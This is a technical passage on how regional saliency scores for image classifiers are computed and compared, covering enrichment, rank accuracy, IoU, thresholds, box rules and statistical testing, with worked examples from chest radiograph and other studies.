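Take an image of 100 pixels with a small lesion inside a lung:

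| Region | Pixels | Regional mean | Total | Mass share | Enrichment | Highest possible enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 4 | 5 | 20 | 25% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Rest of the lung | 36 | 1 | 36 | 45% | 1.25 | 2.78 |
| Background | 60 | 0.4 | 24 | 30% | 0.5 | 1.67 |

The lesion has the smallest mass share but the highest regional mean. A researcher could truthfully report that 75% of the saliency lies outside the lesion, or that saliency is more than twelve times as dense on the lesion as on the background. The scores also depend on whether the regions are nested. The whole lung, including the lesion, has a mass share of 70% and an enrichment of 1.75.

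Mass share does not depend on where in the region the saliency falls. A uniform map gives each region a share equal to the fraction of the image it covers, here 4%, 36% and 60%. A random map with no positional bias does the same on average. A share of 45% therefore means little without knowing that the region covers 36% of the image.

The share can also be high when the map misses much of the region. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) make this point about explanations of text classifiers. Suppose a sentence has four words, the first two are relevant, and the explanation gives the words 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1. The mass share is 0.9, even though one relevant word receives nothing. They chose this measure because it allows for a classifier that may need only one of the two words. They also scored random explanations to see what an uninformative method would achieve.

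The regional mean removes the effect of region size but still depends on the map's overall scale. Multiplying every value by ten multiplies the mean by ten. In an even map, every region has the same mean as the whole image, but that value is arbitrary. Rescaling each map so that its highest value is 1 makes the means depend on that one value. In the example, the lesion's mean would become 1 and the remaining lung's would become 0.2. If a single stray background pixel had a value of 50, they would instead become 0.1 and 0.02.

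Enrichment is the regional mean divided by the mean of the whole image. For the lesion, it is 5/0.8 = 6.25. Enrichment ranks the regions of one image in the same order as the regional mean, but it does not depend on the map's scale. Because a mass share cannot exceed 1, enrichment cannot exceed |Ω|/|R|, and this limit is much lower for large regions than for small ones.

Chapagai and colleagues use enrichment because hospitals frame the chest differently, so the same behaviour would produce different raw shares. Enrichment corrects for this exactly when the saliency is spread evenly, but it can create a difference where there was none when the saliency is concentrated. If all the saliency lies in the chest, enrichment is 2 where the chest covers half the image and 1.25 where it covers 80%, although the mass share is 100% in both cases. Reporting the region's coverage beside its enrichment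 would let readers see how close a score is to its maximum.

### Scores against a reference mask

For use with reference masks, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed relevance mass accuracy, which is the mass share under another name, and rank accuracy, which uses only the order of the pixels. If the reference mask G has K pixels and T is the set of the K most salient pixels in the image, then

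rank accuracy = |T ∩ G| / K

In the 100-pixel example, the four most salient pixels are the four pixels of the lesion, so the map's rank accuracy is 1, but its mass share is only 0.25. Low-valued saliency in the rest of the image reduces the mass share but does not affect the rank accuracy, so a map can have a high rank accuracy even when most of its saliency lies outside the lesion. Raising the background from 0.4 to 4.9 would leave the rank accuracy at 1 and cut the mass share to 0.06.

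The rank accuracy expected from a random ranking depends on the size of the mask. If the image has N pixels and the mask covers K of them, each mask pixel has a probability of K/N of being ranked among the top K. On average, K × K/N mask pixels will be in the top K. Dividing by K gives an expected rank accuracy of K/N, the mask's share of the image.

Cedro and Chlebus used three datasets with very different masks, so the floor for the scores also varies widely. For each dataset, the table compares the highest average rank accuracy across all their networks and explanation methods with the floor implied by the average mask.

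| Reference mask | Floor | Highest rank accuracy | Highest divided by floor | Part of the distance from floor to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1.4% | 3.3% | 2.4 | 2% |
| COVID-19 infection | 18.1% | 37.7% | 2.1 | 24% |
| Pets | 29.7% | 45.8% | 1.5 | 23% |

Pets have the highest raw score but the smallest ratio of score to floor. The ratio favours small masks, because its maximum is 71 for an average collapsed lung and only 3.4 for an average pet. The last column corrects for this and puts collapsed lungs far behind. Neither correction shows which dataset has the best maps, but both show that raw scores are not comparable across datasets. The lowest score for pets, 29.3%, is almost nine times the highest for collapsed lungs, yet it is about what a random ranking would achieve.

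The pointing game tests whether the map's highest point lies inside the reference mask, so the rest of the map doesn't affect the score. A randomly placed peak hits with a probability equal to the mask's share of the image. But objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, and Arras and colleagues cite earlier research in which always pointing at the centre of the image did well. Central masks are a problem for the other floors too, because a map that highlights the middle of every image can then beat the floor for a random ranking without containing any information about the classifier.

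Intersection over union (IoU) compares two areas, so it first requires a threshold that turns the map into a marked area B. Then

IoU = |B ∩ G| / |B ∪ G|

For the lesion in the example, a threshold of 2 marks only the lesion and gives an IoU of 1, while a threshold of 0.5 marks the whole lung and gives 4/40 = 0.1. Arras and colleagues object that IoU favours maps that cover the entire object, although a classifier may have used only part of it. A map that marks half of the object and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, the same as a map that marks the whole object and an equal area of background.

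The IoU expected by chance depends on the size of the marked area as well as the size of the mask. If B is a random selection covering a fraction b of the image, and the mask G covers a fraction a, their overlap covers about ab and their union about a + b − ab, so the expected IoU is roughly ab/(a + b − ab). When B and G are the same size, the expected IoU is 0.7% for the average collapsed lung and 17% for the average pet. Marking the whole image raises these figures to 1.4% and 29.7%, so an uninformative map can improve its IoU just by marking more of the image.

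The last score, Dual-Polarity Precision, is the measure for signed maps that Cedro and Chlebus proposed. Let L₊ contain the map's positive values, with zeros elsewhere, and L₋ the sizes of its negative values. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the definition is

P₊ = Σ_{u in G} L₊(u) / Σ_{u in Ω} L₊(u)

P₋ = Σ_{u outside G} L₋(u) / Σ_{u in Ω} L₋(u)

Dual-Polarity Precision = (P₊ + P₋) / 2

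The score does not depend on the relative amounts of positive and negative saliency. Suppose a map has 99 units of positive saliency and 1 unit of negative saliency, all inside the mask. Then P₊ is 1 and P₋ is 0, so the score is 0.5, the same as for a random map.

For a random signed map, P₊ is about a and P₋ about 1 − a, so the score is about 0.5 whatever the size of the mask. For maps without negative values, such as those from Grad-CAM, the baseline is a/2, because Cedro and Chlebus's formulas give an even map a P₋ of 0 and a P₊ of a. Cedro and Chlebus give this baseline as 0. For pets, a/2 is 0.149, and the Grad-CAM scores ranged from 0.155 to 0.225, which Cedro and Chlebus describe as clearly above the baseline. The best network's maps are about 1.5 times as concentrated on the animal as an even map, but those of the two transformers, at 0.155 and 0.158, are barely distinguishable from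 one.

### Signs before and after adding up

Most of these statistics require a map without negative values, but many methods produce signed maps. Researchers can remove the signs before or after summing the values, and the order changes the result.

Gradient methods give a value for each of a colour image's three channels, so each pixel's three values must be combined before they are summed over a region. If the values are +3, −2 and −1, the pixel's saliency is 0 if the software adds them and then takes the absolute value, 6 if it adds their absolute values, and 3 if it discards the negative values before adding. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to combine the channels, so they tried ten and reported the best result for each combination of explanation method and score. Their results therefore show how well an explanation method can score when a reference mask is available to guide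 that choice, which it is not in ordinary use.

The choice between signed and absolute values also matters when adding over the pixels of a region. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, integrated gradients for "cat" had positive and negative values on both animals. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the sum was positive over the cat's box and negative over the dog's, which fits the fact that the dog lowers the probability of "cat". Summing absolute values would have made the dog seem to support "cat".

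Taking absolute values before summing also counts noise as saliency. Random positive and negative errors largely cancel in a signed sum over many pixels, but their absolute values add up in proportion to the region's area. If noise adds 2 to every pixel in the 100-pixel example, the lesion's mass share falls from 25% to 10%, closer to the 4% it would have in an even map. The totals that Vangala and colleagues report for the area outside the body use absolute values, so they may include some accumulated noise.

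When several maps are averaged, as when interpolating between grid cells, the result depends on whether negative values are set to zero before or after. Chapagai and colleagues average the Grad-CAM map of each radiograph with that of its mirror image, flipped back, after Grad-CAM has set negative values to zero. A location with values of +4 and −2 before that step therefore gets an average of 2 instead of 1.

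### Empty maps and ties

A Grad-CAM map can be zero everywhere. In a network with global average pooling and a linear layer, this happens when no location contributes positively to the class score, which is then no higher than the bias. Empty maps are therefore more likely for classes the network scores low, so excluding them does not remove images at random.

The mass share of an empty map is 0/0, so the software needs a rule for such maps. The Idiap code returns 0. Chapagai and colleagues set enrichment to 1, the value for a map spread evenly over the image, but count an empty map as a miss in the pointing game and in IoU. Arras and colleagues discard empty Grad-CAM maps. If 90 out of 100 maps have an enrichment of 1.6 and 10 are empty, the average is 1.44 when empty maps score 0, 1.54 when they score 1 and 1.6 when they are discarded.

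A zero from the Idiap code can also mean that the saliency lies entirely outside the region, or that the region is empty. The code accepts signed maps, and returns 0 if a map's values cancel exactly. If they almost cancel, it divides by a number close to zero and the result can be very large.

Rank accuracy has a related problem with ties. Arras and colleagues define it for pixels in strictly decreasing order, but in an empty map every pixel is tied, so the top K are whichever ones the sorting routine returns first. Partial ties are more common. Feature permutation, one of the methods that Cedro and Chlebus tested, gives all 256 pixels of a 16 by 16 patch the same value. The average mask for a collapsed lung has 709 pixels, so the top 709 would consist of two whole patches and 197 pixels of a third, and the sorting routine would determine which 197.

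## How thresholds and box rules change the result

A mass share can use every value in a map, but many studies discard the low values first. IoU always needs a threshold, and comparing a map with an annotated box also requires a rule for turning the remaining pixels into a box. These choices can change a result by more than the difference between two explanation methods' scores.

### Common threshold rules

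Many studies keep only the pixels above a fixed fraction of the map's maximum. In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, a preprint on recognising ships and aircraft in radar images, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew a box around the largest connected area above the threshold. In their worked example, a threshold of 30% of the maximum gave a box with too much background, 45% gave a satisfactory box, and higher thresholds gave a box that covered only part of the object. When they tried three thresholds on several images, the best one differed from image to image.

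A threshold set at a fraction of the map's maximum always marks at least one pixel, so even a map with hardly any saliency produces a marked area. For maps with negative values, some software sets the threshold at a fraction of the range instead. If the values run from −4 to +6, a threshold at half the maximum is +3, while a threshold halfway through the range is +1 and marks a larger area.

A top-percentage rule keeps a fixed share of the pixels, such as the highest 20%. All maps then have the same marked area, so the rule includes weak pixels when a map has one small peak and leaves out strong pixels when the peak is broad.

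Otsu's method, which Vangala and colleagues used to separate the body from the background, can also split a saliency map. It tries every threshold and picks the one with the highest value of

w₁ × w₂ × (m₁ − m₂)²

where w₁ and w₂ are the fractions of pixels on each side of the threshold and m₁ and m₂ are their average values. In the 100-pixel example, separating the lesion from everything else gives 0.04 × 0.96 × (5 − 0.625)² = 0.74. Separating the whole lung from the background gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.4 − 0.4)² = 0.24, so the method marks only the lesion. Nobody has to choose a number, but the method returns a split even when the values don't form two groups.

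If the reference mask has K pixels, researchers can mark the K most salient pixels in the map, as rank accuracy does. IoU then adds no information beyond rank accuracy. If the rank accuracy is q, the marked region and the mask share qK pixels and together cover (2 − q)K, so the IoU is q/(2 − q). For example, a rank accuracy of 0.5 always gives an IoU of 0.33. This rule gives every marked region the correct size in advance, and it can't be used on images without a mask.

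Researchers can also tune the threshold on annotated images. Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021), in *On the Overlap Between Grad-CAM Saliency Maps and Explainable Visual Features in Skin Cancer Images*, compared maps with masks of features that dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks. They tried 11 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Depending on the feature, the best threshold was between 0.4 and 0.7 for the VGG16 network and between 0.3 and 0.7 for ResNet-50. VGG16's highest average IoU for any single feature was only 0.141, even at the best threshold.

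Nunnari and colleagues concluded that the best threshold for a dataset cannot be calculated in advance, and suggested letting dermatologists adjust it. An adjustable threshold may help dermatologists explore an image, but it makes the map weaker evidence, because they can move the threshold until the map matches what they expected.

### How a threshold can hide the background

The 100-pixel example has 4 lesion pixels with a saliency of 5 each, 36 other lung pixels with 1 each and 60 background pixels with 0.4 each. The table shows how the remaining saliency is divided under different rules.

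| Rule | Pixels kept | IoU with lesion | Lesion's share | Rest of lung's share | Background's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 0.04 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| 15% of the maximum | 40 | 0.10 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Top 20% of pixels | 20 | 0.20 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Half of the maximum | 4 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The top 20% consists of the lesion and 16 of the 36 tied lung pixels, which the sorting routine picks arbitrarily.)

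All three thresholds reduce the background's share from 30% to zero. If this were an exact CAM map, the background would supply 30% of the class score, excluding the bias, but a study using any of these thresholds would report that it supplied nothing.

A threshold checks each pixel separately, so it can discard a region whose pixels each have low saliency but together hold a large share of the total. Suppose each background pixel had a saliency of 2.4 instead of 0.4. The background would then hold 144 of 200 units, or 72% of the saliency. But 2.4 is still below half of the maximum, so thresholding at that level would still assign 100% of the saliency to the lesion. A classifier that relied on something spread across the whole image, such as the grain produced by one hospital's scanner, could have a map like this.

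Shahi and Bagale discard low values to suppress background noise, which is a legitimate reason to use a threshold because noise can add up over a large region. But a low value may be noise or weak evidence, and the threshold removes both. Reporting how much saliency was discarded would at least show how much the result depends on the assumption that low values are noise. In the example, the half-maximum rule discards 75% of the saliency.

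### The Lung Attention Ratio

Shahi and Bagale call their regional score the Lung Attention Ratio. It is the share of mass in the top 20% of Grad-CAM values that falls inside a fixed lung area, which excludes the image borders and everything below the diaphragm. The table gives their published averages and standard deviations.

| Network | Normal | Bacterial pneumonia | Viral pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
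| ResNet-18 | 0.547 ± 0.157 | 0.242 ± 0.137 | 0.375 ± 0.158 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.593 ± 0.119 | 0.320 ± 0.086 | 0.272 ± 0.190 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.448 ± 0.241 | 0.417 ± 0.128 | 0.429 ± 0.143 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.589 ± 0.163 | 0.343 ± 0.163 | 0.225 ± 0.214 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.612 ± 0.128 | 0.410 ± 0.201 | 0.409 ± 0.180 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 0.553 ± 0.184 | 0.693 ± 0.072 | 0.584 ± 0.280 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.172 ± 0.038 | 0.605 ± 0.133 | 0.381 ± 0.096 |

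In five of the seven networks, the ratio is higher for normal radiographs than for either type of pneumonia. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the heatmaps, in which activation for pneumonia is concentrated within the lungs and activation for normal radiographs is diffuse and often extends beyond them. The maps are not entirely comparable, because each one explains the class that the network predicted, so a map for a normal radiograph usually shows evidence for "normal". But the ratios do not support the idea that disease shifts these five networks' saliency into the lungs.

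The threshold makes the figures harder to interpret. "Top 20% of activation values" could mean the highest-ranking fifth of the pixels or the values above 80% of the maximum. In the 100-pixel example, the first reading would put 56% of the retained saliency on the lesion, and the second would put 100% there. Discarding low values also tends to raise the ratio for the lung area if the map's peak lies in the lungs, and to lower it if the peak lies on a shoulder or a text marker. Shahi and Bagale do not report the ratio without the threshold, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

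The paper also does not give the fraction of the image that the fixed lung area covers, so readers cannot calculate enrichment or tell which ratios are better than an even map would achieve. The averages come from a subset of the test images that the paper describes as representative. Using the same subset for all seven networks makes the comparison between them fairer, but the paper does not give the subset's size or explain how it was selected. Without the number of images, readers cannot convert the standard deviations into margins of error for the averages.

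### Box size in a test with 984 boxes

The effect of thresholds is easier to measure when there are annotated boxes. The preprint *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) used ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection of 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients. Software extracted the labels for 14 findings from written reports. For 8 of these findings, the collection also includes 984 boxes on 880 images, with 79 to 180 boxes per finding. A radiologist drew each box after seeing the keyword the software had extracted.

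Qiu compared CAM, Grad-CAM and Qiu's own method, PACE, on a DenseNet-121 trained three times from different random starting points. PACE multiplies the CAM map by an anomaly map. A separate network, trained without disease labels, makes the anomaly map by comparing each patch of the radiograph with the same position in 1,000 other radiographs. PACE is therefore high in patches that raise the classifier's score for the finding and also look unusual. Qiu presents PACE as a way to locate disease, not to explain the classifier. When Qiu covered parts of the image, PACE tracked the classifier's behaviour less closely than CAM and Grad-CAM did.

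To obtain a box, Qiu set the threshold at half of the map's range, took the largest connected area above it, and drew the smallest upright box around that area. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box reached a set level, such as 0.1.

With the same threshold, the median box was 5.92 times the size of the annotated one for CAM, 2.80 times for Grad-CAM and 1.40 times for PACE. The gap between CAM and Grad-CAM probably comes from the negative values, which Grad-CAM drops. A threshold set at half of the range is lower when the map extends below zero, so CAM marks a larger area.

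A box that is too large has a limited IoU even if it is in the right place. Let the annotated box have area A and the predicted box area rA, with r at least 1. Their overlap cannot be larger than the annotated box, and their union cannot be smaller than the predicted one, so

IoU = overlap / union ≤ A / (rA) = 1/r

A predicted box with r times the area of the annotated box has an IoU of at most 1/r, which it reaches when it contains the whole annotated box, even off-centre. This limit is 0.17 for CAM's median box, 0.36 for Grad-CAM's and 0.71 for PACE's. A box that is r times too small also has an IoU of at most 1/r. A predicted box can therefore have up to ten times the annotated area and still meet a required IoU of 0.1, but at most twice that area if the required IoU is 0.5.

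Some studies divide the overlap by the area of the predicted box instead of by the union. This removes the penalty for small boxes, since a single-pixel box scores 1 if it lies anywhere on the finding. Qiu also reports this measure but relies on IoU for the main claims.

Qiu then varied the threshold, which changes the size of the boxes without changing the maps. The table gives the fraction of the 984 boxes that reached each IoU.

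| Map | Threshold (fraction of range) | Median box area | IoU of at least 0.1 | IoU of at least 0.25 | IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.50 | 5.92 × | 0.527 | 0.305 | 0.141 |
| CAM | 0.70 | 2.09 × | 0.588 | 0.373 | 0.071 |
| CAM | 0.75 | 1.45 × | 0.586 | 0.359 | 0.059 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.80 × | 0.569 | 0.353 | 0.123 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 1.78 × | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.073 |
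| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.36 × | 0.578 | 0.354 | 0.053 |
| PACE | 0.50 | 1.40 × | 0.636 | 0.410 | 0.097 |

PACE's advantage over CAM was 0.108 when all thresholds were 0.50 and the required IoU was 0.1. Raising CAM's threshold to 0.75, which made the boxes about the same size, reduced the advantage to 0.050, so more than half of it had come from CAM's oversized boxes. The advantage over Grad-CAM, whose boxes were less oversized, fell only from 0.067 to 0.058. Both remaining advantages were statistically significant for all three trained networks.

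When the required IoU is 0.5, which method scores higher depends on box size. PACE trails CAM by 0.043 at the common threshold, where CAM's boxes are larger, and leads by 0.038 at matched area. The larger boxes help CAM, probably because some findings, such as an enlarged heart, have large annotated boxes that a small box cannot match. Qiu does not settle which comparison should count, because that would require choosing the threshold on other annotated images, and ChestX-ray14 has none.

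Box size can also make a useless addition look helpful. Qiu averaged the CAM maps of all training images labelled with a finding and multiplied each new CAM map by this average. At the common threshold, accuracy at an IoU of 0.1 rose by 0.049, but the boxes also shrank from 5.92 to 2.55 times the annotated size. At matched area, accuracy fell by 0.014, which was not statistically significant.

On a second dataset, CheXlocalize, which gave 2,744 boxes on 584 images, the bias favoured CAM instead. CAM's median box was 3.56 times the target's size, and PACE's was 0.76 times. A box 3.56 times the target's size has an IoU of 0.28 if it contains the whole target, so it passes a required IoU of 0.1. At that threshold, CAM led by 0.056. When Qiu adjusted both methods to produce boxes slightly smaller than the target, PACE led by 0.013, which was not statistically significant. At required IoUs of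 0.25 and 0.5, PACE led by 0.075 and 0.028, and both leads were significant.

### Turning marked pixels into a box

Pixels above a threshold often form several separate areas. If both lungs contain fluid, for example, a map may mark one area on each side. A box around the larger area misses the other lung, while a box around both also contains the heart and spine.

Qiu compared three rules at a threshold of 0.50, drawing the box around the largest connected area, the connected area that contains the map's maximum, or all marked pixels. The table gives the fraction of boxes that reached an IoU of 0.1.

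| Map | Largest area | Area with the maximum | All marked pixels | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.527 | 0.522 | 0.507 | 0.021 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.569 | 0.561 | 0.557 | 0.012 |
| PACE | 0.636 | 0.420 | 0.440 | 0.216 |

PACE is the best of the three methods under the largest-area rule and the worst under the other two rules, so its advantage depends on the rule as well as on the map. Results from CAM and Grad-CAM alone could have suggested that the choice of rule hardly matters.

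CAM and Grad-CAM produce diffuse maps that usually form a single blob, so the three rules give similar boxes. PACE's maps are concentrated in several separate places. Its median box around all marked pixels was 4.74 times as large as its median box around the largest area, compared with 1.31 times for CAM and 1.44 times for Grad-CAM. Across 13 kinds of map, those with higher ratios changed more when the rule changed (rank correlation 0.90). All 13 came from one type of network and many shared components, so Qiu treats the relationship as a useful diagnostic rather than a law.

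The drop to 0.420 also suggests that PACE's highest value often lies in a different area from the finding. A map can therefore score well when a box is drawn around its largest area but poorly in the pointing game, which uses only the location of the highest value.

The largest-area rule can also make a box grow when the threshold rises. Suppose a map has a compact area of 6 × 6 = 36 pixels and an L-shaped area of 30 pixels, with arms 15 and 16 pixels long. The compact area is larger, so the box is drawn around it and covers 36 pixels. If a slightly higher threshold trims the compact area to 5 × 5 pixels but leaves the L intact, the L becomes the largest area, and its box covers 15 × 16 = 240 pixels. When Qiu raised PACE's threshold from 0.50 to 0.55, 58% of the boxes whose size could be recovered became larger, typically by a factor of 1.85 and in one case by 14.9. A switch between areas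 is the natural explanation, but Qiu did not inspect the maps to confirm it.

### Testing a region on the image that selected it

Once a threshold has marked a region, a researcher may want to test whether the region really differs from the rest of the image. The usual p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one, and it assumes that the region was chosen without looking at the image. But the map is calculated from the image, so the researcher is using the same data to choose the region and to test it.

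Suppose an image is 100 pixels of random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a map marks every pixel above 0. The marked pixels will average about 0.8 and the rest about −0.8. For two groups of 50 pixels chosen in advance, the standard error of the difference would be 0.2. The observed difference of 1.6 is eight times that, so the p-value is below one in a trillion, even though the image contains only noise. Real saliency maps depend less directly on brightness, so the bias is generally smaller, but it has the same cause.

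The standard remedy is to choose the region on one part of the data and test it on another. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* that this method cannot be used on a single case, such as one patient's scan. Correcting for every region the map could have marked is possible but very strict, because an image of n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions.

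Selective inference instead compares the observed image only with images that would have led to the same region. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied it to CAM maps of brain scans. Their method works as follows:

1. They threshold the CAM map to obtain the region, and calculate the difference between the scan's average brightness there and that of a healthy person's scan in the same place.
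2. They vary this difference while keeping everything else about the two scans fixed. This produces a line of hypothetical scans, each with its own difference z.
3. They work out for which values of z the network and the threshold would mark exactly the same region. Many convolutional networks are made up of linear pieces, so software can calculate these intervals exactly.
4. They calculate the p-value within those intervals only:

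p = P(|Z| ≥ |z_observed|, given that Z lies in the intervals)

Suppose the observed difference is 2.5 standard errors, and the network marks this region only when the difference is above 2. The ordinary p-value is 0.012. But by chance alone, 27% of differences above 2 would also be above 2.5, so the selective p-value is 0.27.

Miwa and colleagues checked error rates on 1,000 pairs of noise-only images at each of four image sizes. A valid test at the 0.05 level should find a difference in about 5% of these pairs. The selective test kept to this rate, unlike the ordinary test. The selective test also detected real differences more often than a test corrected for all possible regions. Shiraishi and colleagues compared the marked region with the rest of the same image and obtained the same result at the 0.05 and 0.01 levels.

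For two brain scans without a tumour, the ordinary p-values were both 0.00, while the selective ones were 0.43 and 0.78. For a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was still only 0.0002. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024) extended the method to transformers in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*. Transformers are not made up of linear pieces, so they searched the line of hypothetical images with a grid of varying fineness. Their example without a tumour had an ordinary p-value of 0.000 and a selective one of 0.801. These scans illustrate the method, but the evidence on error rates comes from the simulations.

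All three papers test the brightness of the image, not what the classifier relies on. A bright text marker in the corner of a radiograph could produce a very small, valid p-value even if the classifier did not use it. The guarantee assumes normally distributed noise whose variance is known or can be estimated from other data. It covers selection by one stated threshold, so it does not hold if the researcher tries several and reports the most favourable one.

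### Threshold curves, matched areas and fixed thresholds

Researchers who only need a mass share can avoid the threshold. Otherwise, they can calculate the score at every threshold and plot the results as a curve. In the 100-pixel example, the background's share is 30% up to a threshold of 8% of the maximum and zero above it. The lesion's share is 25% up to a threshold of 8%, 36% between 8% and 20%, and 100% above 20%. The curve shows both the concentrated peak and the weak saliency around it, which no single threshold does. Plotting the fraction of saliency discarded at each threshold would also show how much of the map each score is based on.

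Comparisons between explanation methods should use boxes or marked areas of the same size. A top-percentage rule equalises the marked areas without annotations, but the boxes drawn around them can still differ, because scattered pixels need a larger box than a compact group. The median box area and the box rule are therefore worth reporting with every result. A comparison at one matched size can also favour a method that does best at that size. PACE's accuracy at an IoU of 0.1 ranged from 0.083 to 0.636 over the thresholds that Qiu tried, while CAM's ranged only from 0.352 to 0.588. Qiu therefore also compared PACE with each of the other methods at that method's own best threshold, and PACE scored 0.047 higher than CAM and 0.055 higher than Grad-CAM.

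The threshold and the box rule should be fixed before anyone sees the final scores, ideally using annotated images from other patients. Tuning them on the test images is a form of training on the annotations, even if the classifier itself is never given the boxes. Qiu cites an earlier re-evaluation of localisation methods for everyday photographs, in which much of the reported progress disappeared under a fair protocol. PACE has this weakness too, as Qiu acknowledges. Qiu chose PACE's threshold, box rule, anomaly network and way of combining the two maps on the same 984 boxes used to score it. When Qiu applied the finished method unchanged to CheXlocalize, it ranked second of the three methods compared.

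## Combining regional scores across many images

A regional score describes one saliency map, but claims about a classifier usually rest on an average over hundreds or thousands of maps. Averaging reduces noise that varies from image to image, but it also hides real differences between images. Which differences it hides depends on what researchers average.

Even a simple mass share can be averaged across images in two ways. Suppose one map has 9 of its 10 units of saliency in the region, and another has 9 of its 90 units there. The shares are 90% and 10%, so their average is 50%. If the two maps are added first, the region has 18 of 100 units, or 18%. Averaging the shares gives every image the same weight, while adding the maps first gives more weight to images whose maps have more total saliency, which for exact CAM maps are the images with the highest class scores.

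### Global Saliency

Pfau and colleagues introduced Global Saliency in 2019 to measure how much a network relies on one suspected cue, such as ink markings on photographs of skin lesions. Hinns and Martens describe the method in their 2025 preprint, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. It uses a segmentation network trained to outline the cue, calculates the mean saliency inside the outline for each image, and averages those means over the dataset.

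Like any regional mean, the average has no natural scale, so a score of 15 means little on its own, as Hinns and Martens point out. Comparisons are more informative, such as whether ink scores higher than the lesion, or whether ink scores higher in one version of a network than in another. The average also hides variation between images. Three images with regional means of 15 have the same average as three with means of 1, 1 and 43. Because researchers must choose the region before applying the method, they cannot use it to find a shortcut that nobody suspected.

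### Segment Attribution Tables and missing segments

Hinns and Martens extend this approach to many regions at once. For each image, they make a Segment Attribution Table with one row per named segment, such as a dog's eyes or ears. Each row lists the segment's mean saliency, rank within the image, size, position and total saliency. They tried this on 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, using an open-vocabulary segmentation model to look for 12 segments. ChatGPT proposed the list of segments, and they edited it. They also widened each mask by two pixels, because saliency was often highest at the edges.

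If the map has negative values, the software averages over the segment first and then takes the absolute value. A segment that consistently counts against the class therefore scores as high as one that consistently supports it.

Software will not find every segment in every image, so Hinns and Martens define two ways of combining the tables. Relative aggregation averages a segment's score over the images where the software found it. Absolute aggregation counts the segment as zero in all the other images. The two are related by

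absolute average = relative average × (images with the segment / all images)

Suppose the software finds a head in all 100 photographs, with a mean saliency of 2, and a collar in 30, with a mean saliency of 4. The collar scores higher under relative aggregation (4 to 2), but the head scores higher under absolute aggregation (2 to 1.2). If 60 of the dogs were wearing collars and the software missed half of them, the collar's absolute average should have been 2.4, assuming the missed collars had the same mean saliency as the others. Absolute aggregation counts a zero both when a dog has no collar and when the software misses one. Only the first zero is correct, so a segment can look important just because it is easy to detect.

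Ranks have a similar problem. In absolute aggregation, a missing segment is ranked one place below the last segment found in that image. A missing segment is ranked fifth in an image where the software finds 4 segments, while the least salient segment is ranked twelfth in an image where it finds all 12. A segment can therefore get a better rank by being missed than by being found with little saliency. Ranks also discard the size of the differences, so mean saliencies of 100, 2 and 1 get the same ranks as 3, 2 and 1. However, ranks make maps with different scales comparable.

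Hinns and Martens compared six explanation methods on the Chihuahua photographs and found that the rankings largely agreed. They warn that this agreement can be misleading, because all six rankings place undetected segments last and so favour the segments that the software finds most often. They use absolute aggregation by default because their significance test compares segments within the same image and needs a value for each one. To compensate, they show each segment's relative rank and the number of images containing it, since a segment found in only two images can rank first under relative aggregation.

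### Activation rates

Another approach is to count the images in which a region is highlighted. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MVBeetle*, trained networks to recognise 43 species of leaf beetle from photographs taken from above, the side and below. They kept the top 20% of Grad-CAM activation and noted which body parts it highlighted. For each subfamily and view, a body part's activation rate is the percentage of images in which it is highlighted. One image can count towards several body parts, so the rates can add up to more than 100%.

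For flea beetles, which have enlarged hind legs for jumping, the activation rate for legs was 86.7% overall and 95.0% in the view from above. For the other subfamily, antennae had the highest overall rate, at 71.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network relies on biologically meaningful features rather than the background.

The rates are weak evidence for this conclusion. All the listed regions are parts of the beetle, so an activated area covering a leg and a large patch of leaf counts only as leg activation. The rates also do not reflect the amount of saliency, and the formula does not specify how much activation a body part needs to count.

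Liu and colleagues do not compare the rates with a chance level, which could be high. For ResNet-50, one of the networks they used, the map starts as a 7 by 7 grid, so the top 20% is about 10 of 49 cells. If a body part covers 5 cells, at least one of 10 randomly placed cells would fall on it in 70% of images. If it covers 10 cells, the figure rises to 92%. Cells with high activation usually cluster together, which would lower these figures, but long legs or antennae that cross much of the image would still be easy to hit by chance.

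The rates may also be based on few images. The rates for single views fit denominators of 20 for flea beetles and 23 for the other subfamily, which are the numbers of species in the two groups. For example, the 95.0% for flea beetles' legs seen from above is 19 out of 20, and the 87.0% for the other subfamily's antennae seen from above is 20 out of 23. This suggests, but does not prove, that each rate is based on one image per species. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the flea beetles' legs runs from about 76% to 99%. Combining species also hides differences between them, even though the network's task was to tell species apart.

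### Rare cues and cues that move

Many shortcuts appear in only some of the images. Hinns and Martens cite a well-known case in which about 20% of the horse photographs in a public training set had a watermark. Suppose a watermark attracts 60% of the saliency whenever it is present, appears equally often in each of the four corners, and is the only thing in the corners that attracts any saliency. If 20% of the images have the watermark, its apparent importance depends on the average:

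| What is averaged | Result |
|---|---|
| Watermark's share, over images that have one | 60% |
| Watermark's share, over all images | 12% |
| Watermark's median share, over all images | 0% |
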